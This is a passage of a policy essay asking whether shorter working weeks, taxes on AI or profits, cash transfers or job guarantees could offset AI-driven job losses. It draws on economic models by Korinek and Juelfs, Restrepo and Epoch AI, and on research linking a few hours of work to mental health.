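A tax on automated labour, which OpenAI has proposed, could in principle both raise money for subsidies and cancel the incentive to automate. In the example above, a 25 percent tax would raise the price of AI from $35 an hour to $43.75, and the manager would again leave those 360 hours to people.

A tax on companies' AI spending would raise little because they spend very little on AI. Baslandze and colleagues report that the typical small company expected to spend $357 per employee on it in 2026 and the typical large one $258. A 25 percent tax on that would raise less than $90 per employee a year, while the subsidy would cost $8,400. Heavy users spend far more, and spending will grow, but the tax would have to be enormous to pay for a general 32-hour week any time soon.

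Automated labour is also hard to define. An accountant who uses AI to check her work and a company that uses it to replace her may buy the same subscription. Taxing both would slow the productivity growth that is supposed to make shorter hours affordable. If the tax keeps people in their jobs, it raises less money.

Taxing profits would be more practical, because it takes money from companies that have gained from AI without requiring anyone to define AI. The government could then collect from the software company and support the restaurant. Employers as a group would still pay, but each employer's share would depend on how much it had gained rather than how many people it employed.

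### Production moving abroad

Any of these charges gives companies a reason to move work to countries that don't impose them. A call centre whose costs per call rise by 15 percent competes with centres abroad whose costs haven't changed, and a company that pays a tax on AI at home can run the same software on servers elsewhere. Demand for labour is therefore likely to be most sensitive to its cost in businesses that sell across borders. Subsidies for those businesses would limit the losses but could provoke trade disputes.

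A government could avoid some of this by taxing sales instead of production, since a sales tax applies to imports too. Customers would then pay for the shorter week directly. Restaurants and builders can't move abroad to escape higher labour costs, but they are among the employers for whom AI has saved the least, so they would need the most help.

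## Would shorter hours still help if AI could do most work?

Cutting the work week by a couple of hours would share out the job losses measured so far. Suppose AI goes much further and, over ten years, reduces the hours of work employers want by 10 percent, by half or by 90 percent. The table shows what would happen if a country shared the remaining hours equally among people who now work 40 hours a week for $1,000, assuming they can all do each other's jobs.

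| Fall in hours of work | Equal week | Weekly pay at $25 an hour | Weekly pay if hourly pay falls by a fifth | Hourly pay needed to keep $1,000 | Average cut each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 hours | $900 | $720 | $27.78 | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 20 hours | $500 | $400 | $50 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 4 hours | $100 | $80 | $250 | 3 hours 36 minutes |

German metalworkers went from 40 hours to 35 in eleven years, slightly faster than in the first case. In that case, keeping weekly pay at $1,000 would take an 11 percent rise in hourly pay, which productivity growth of 1.1 percent a year would cover. American productivity has grown about twice as fast since 2019, so workers could keep their weekly pay and still get some raises. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes the sociologist Brendan Burchell as saying that Britain could reach a four-day week within a decade if it took its productivity gains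 as free time. That would require productivity growth of about 2.3 percent a year.

In the second case, the legal workweek would have to fall by two hours a year for ten years. The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act and Mexico's reform move at the same pace, but they stop after four years. At the historical rate of decline, about 0.5 percent a year, going from 40 hours to 20 would take almost 140 years. There is also no evidence on how companies manage with a 20-hour week. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* covers cuts in hours at full pay, but most of them left people working 30 to 35 hours a week.

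Timing would be a problem too. If lawmakers schedule a cut from 40 hours a week to 20 and AI removes only 30 percent of the work, employers will still need 28 hours from each person and will be eight hours short. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying each cut to the unemployment rate, but the cuts would then always come after people had lost their jobs.

Hourly pay might not fall in the second case. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that more automation can raise average wages even as workers' share of national income falls, because each worker has more capital to work with. It estimates that this is still true of rich economies, though wages could fall in some sectors. But keeping weekly pay at $1,000 would require hourly pay to double to $50, and many employers would buy more AI long before wages rose that high.

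In the third case, hourly pay would have to rise tenfold, which means 26 percent a year for ten years. A four-hour week is much shorter than the 15-hour week Keynes expected after a century of progress.

### When wages no longer support a household

Sharing out work has been a reasonable way to share income because most people have a similar number of hours to sell. Capital is much less equally distributed, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that AI will therefore increase inequality unless governments step in.

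A shorter week can spread wages across more workers, but it can't raise the total. Suppose each of the claims office's 100 workers supports a household that needs $600 a week. If AI halves the work and hourly pay stays at $25, the office pays $50,000 a week in wages. Split equally, that is $500 per worker, which leaves each household $100 short. The manager could instead give some people enough hours to live on, but the others would then earn even less.

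If AI lowers wages, a strict limit on hours could make it harder for people to earn enough to live on. Someone with no other income who needs $600 a week has to work 24 hours at $25 an hour, or 40 hours at $15. If their wage falls to $15, a 20-hour limit leaves them with half of what they need. Someone with the same needs who gets $400 a week from another source, such as a government payment or dividends, has to work only eight hours at $25. Below a certain wage, people can afford a short week only if they have income that doesn't come from work.

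### Korinek and Juelfs: who should stop working first?

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, consider a future in which wages fall below what a worker needs to survive. A person can't earn more for a job than it costs to have a machine do it. In the past, people moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, but this stops working if machines can do everything. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once machines cost less than a worker's survival needs. This could happen fairly quickly even for jobs that are very expensive to automate. If the cost of replacing a worker starts at $1 billion and halves every two years, it reaches $1,000 in about 40 years.

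Korinek and Juelfs accept that wages fall until employers want to hire everyone who is looking for work, so their argument does not rely on the lump-of-labour fallacy. There would still be jobs, but they wouldn't pay enough to live on, so a policy designed to create more of them would not address the main problem.

Some well-paid jobs might survive because customers prefer people. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of a coffee chain that is undoing some of its automation and hiring more baristas per store. Korinek and Juelfs call such jobs "nostalgic" and doubt there will be enough of them. Customers would have to be able to tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do the job better, and have enough income to pay for human work.

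Korinek and Juelfs then ask how an imaginary planner would divide work and income to maximize total wellbeing. The planner gives everyone the same income but assigns longer hours to people who produce more per hour. As machines produce more, the least productive people stop working first.

Suppose Ann and Ben together have to produce $1,000 of output a week. Ann produces $50 an hour and Ben $10. If they work equal hours, each works 16 hours and 40 minutes. If Ann does all the work, she works 20 hours and Ben has the week off. That is 3 hours and 20 minutes more for Ann, but 13 hours and 20 minutes less in total. An hour of Ben's work would save Ann only 12 minutes, so he should work only if an hour of Ann's free time is worth more than five times as much as an hour of his.

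This is a good argument against insisting that everyone work the same hours, but it assumes that Ben gets half the income without working. If the government can't or won't arrange that, he needs the paid hours. The argument also assumes that the planner knows exactly how productive everyone is. In reality, Ann would have a reason to hide her productivity, because she ends up worse off than Ben. Korinek and Juelfs present the result as an ideal to compare real institutions with. An equal limit on hours is less efficient, but a government can enforce it without knowing what each person can do.

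### Restrepo: wages hold but stop growing

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing (such as producing energy), from supplementary work, which it doesn't (such as live performance). In his model, AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be left entirely to people.

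Wages stay above zero in this model because computing power used for one job can't be used for another. If replacing an hour of an assessor's work would take computing power that could otherwise produce $25 of output, the assessor can earn $25 an hour. But that wage doesn't rise as the economy grows. Suppose workers and the owners of computers each earn $1 trillion in total. If the owners' income rises to $99 trillion and wages stay the same, workers' share of income falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, although they are no poorer.

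By Restrepo's rough figures, that could be years away. Even on his lowest estimate of what a human brain can do, the world's computers would need about 8,000 times their current power to match the brains of eight billion people, which would take 13 years if computing power doubled every year. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that workers' share of income must vanish at all, because rapid progress makes AI equipment obsolete, and this makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating.

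Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market nobody could hire them for less. This argument holds only if skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Farmers in the zone would also need land, and might have to outbid companies that wanted it for data centres. Restrepo accepts this and replies that wages and income from land combined would still rise, but that doesn't help people who own no land.

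Epoch AI, a research group, uses a standard production function to show how wages could fall:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital. Suppose AI systems count as extra workers and increase *L* tenfold. If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and capital stays the same, wages fall by 60 percent because each worker has less capital to work with. If capital also grows tenfold, wages still fall by about 20 percent because *a* and *b* add up to less than one. The sum would be less than one if land or another resource in fixed supply limited growth. Better technology would raise *A* and could offset the fall in wages.

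Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from further automation. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers the value of what they produce.

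If Restrepo is right, people who want 40 hours of work can have it at roughly today's pay, and a compulsory four-hour week would cut their income by 90 percent without relieving any shortage of jobs. If Epoch AI is right, people need a source of income other than work. Either way, most of the gains from AI go to people who own capital, and a law on working hours does not redistribute them.

Shorter hours could still help during the transition. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of computing power slows automation, people have time to change jobs and wages adjust smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by what AI can do, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay in one occupation while pay in others rises. A company agreement to shorten hours could respond to a sudden loss of work, but a national schedule of cutting two hours a year could not.

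### How much work do people need?

Work also gives people a routine, status and a sense of purpose, so a few hours of work might be worth sharing even if they barely affect income. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues asked how many hours people need to work to get the mental-health benefits of a job. They used a British survey that followed people from 2009 to 2018, with about 157,000 observations of 85,000 people aged up to 64. They compared the same people at different times, which removed the effect of anything about them that didn't change, such as their upbringing.

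The main measure was a questionnaire about symptoms of distress, scored from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning better mental health. The table shows the average improvement when people who had been out of work took a job.

| Group | 1–8 hours a week | 36–40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | +1.11 | +1.78 |
| Unemployed women | +0.93 | +1.16 |
| Men not looking for work | +0.38 (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.64 (borderline) |
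| Women not looking for work | +0.83 | +0.73 |

Unemployed men therefore got just over 60 percent of the benefit of full-time work from a job of eight hours or less a week, and unemployed women got 80 percent. The estimate for men is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Life satisfaction also improved among men in jobs with very short hours, but among women it improved only at 20 to 24 hours. For people already in work, no length of working week was clearly best.

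These effects are small and short-term. People might also take a job because they already feel better, but Kamerāde and colleagues found that earlier wellbeing mostly did not predict later hours. Their adjustment for household income is a bigger problem. The results suggest that eight hours of work can be good for someone whose household has enough money, but they don't show how people would feel if they had to live on eight hours' pay. People in very short jobs today may also have chosen them to fit around children or other commitments.

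The kind of work matters as well. In a 2015 European survey, job quality was much more closely related to mental health than hours were (Wang, Kamerāde and Burchell, 2022, *What matters more for employees' mental health*), so eight hours of pointless work might do little good.

Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that sharing out working hours would be better for people's wellbeing than paying a basic income to those without jobs. They would consider a 15-hour week, or several two-month holidays a year. Korinek and Juelfs's model can support this conclusion. In its basic version, even the first hour of work is a sacrifice, so some people should do none. Korinek and Juelfs then add benefits of work such as structure and meaning. If someone's first few hours bring enough of these benefits, the model's planner always leaves them some work, even if it produces nothing. The eight-hour finding suggests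 that many people may be in this position.

Sharing work among this many people would be expensive for employers. At the claims office, recruitment and training cost about $190 a week for each assessor. That adds less than $5 to the cost of each hour worked in a 40-hour week, but $24 in an eight-hour week, which is nearly as much as the hourly wage. Very short weeks would therefore suit jobs that people can learn quickly, and those may be among the first that AI takes over.

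### Can people get the same benefits without a job?

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, looked at people who live without ordinary jobs or don't need one. Losing a job does serious harm. In a Danish study of plant closures, deaths among workers who lost their jobs were 79 percent higher that year and still 11 percent higher 20 years later. Yet over 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives.

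Choice seems to explain much of the difference. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they were forced to stop working, and they do much worse than those who chose to stop. Social expectations matter too. A German study found that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They no longer felt they ought to have a job.

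Both findings complicate the case for sharing out a small amount of work. If nearly everyone worked eight hours a week, nobody would have to feel ashamed of not working full-time. But some people would want more hours and others none, and a uniform limit would take that choice away. Lottery winners are a useful guide to what people do when they can choose. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 percent of winners kept working, and many Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

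People may be able to get the benefits of a few hours' work without an employer. In studies of older adults, those who volunteered for as little as an hour a week had better health and wellbeing, with little further gain after two hours. Korinek and Juelfs think society could eventually treat the end of work as a well-earned retirement and find other sources of structure and friendship, though they expect this to take a generation. Restrepo is less sure about purpose. People now know that others would miss their work if they stopped, and he thinks that would stop being true with AI. If he is right, an eight-hour job would not restore the sense of being needed either.

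Evidence from retirees may not apply to a 25-year-old who has never had a job, because retirees can look back on a career. Healthier people are also more likely to volunteer. Retirement seems to speed up cognitive decline. Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would not be enough on its own, but they infer this from other groups and did not review studies of basic income.

### What shorter hours, cash and guaranteed jobs replace

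| Policy | Income | Employment | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours | Shares out wages, but adds nothing to them | Yes, if there is enough useful work | Yes, for everyone covered |
| Cash transfers | Yes | No | Yes, for those who choose to work less |
| Job guarantee | Yes, at the wage the government sets | Yes | No, unless the jobs are part-time |

If AI cut the amount of human work by 10 percent, wages would still provide most people's income, and a shorter week could give workers more free time instead of putting some of them out of work. With a 50 percent cut, many households would also need cash payments. With a 90 percent cut, those payments would have to provide nearly all their income, and work would be valuable mostly for reasons other than pay. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American would have used up almost all federal revenue in 2022, according to Korinek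 and Juelfs, but an economy in which machines did most of the work could be far richer.

A job guarantee is the most direct way to replace employment, and there is some evidence that it can help. Chan and colleagues cite a study of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men conservation work during the Depression. Taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent. In the Gulf states, well-paid government jobs made people happier but left them dependent on the state when oil revenue fell.

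Governments could combine these policies, for example by paying everyone $400 a week and guaranteeing an eight-hour job to anyone who wants one. It is harder to decide whether people should have to work to receive the money. Korinek and Juelfs oppose a work requirement unless work has benefits that people overlook or that go to others, such as political stability. The eight-hour study gives some reason to think that people without jobs underestimate how much a little work would help them. But Chan and colleagues' evidence on choice suggests that forcing them to work could remove much of the benefit.
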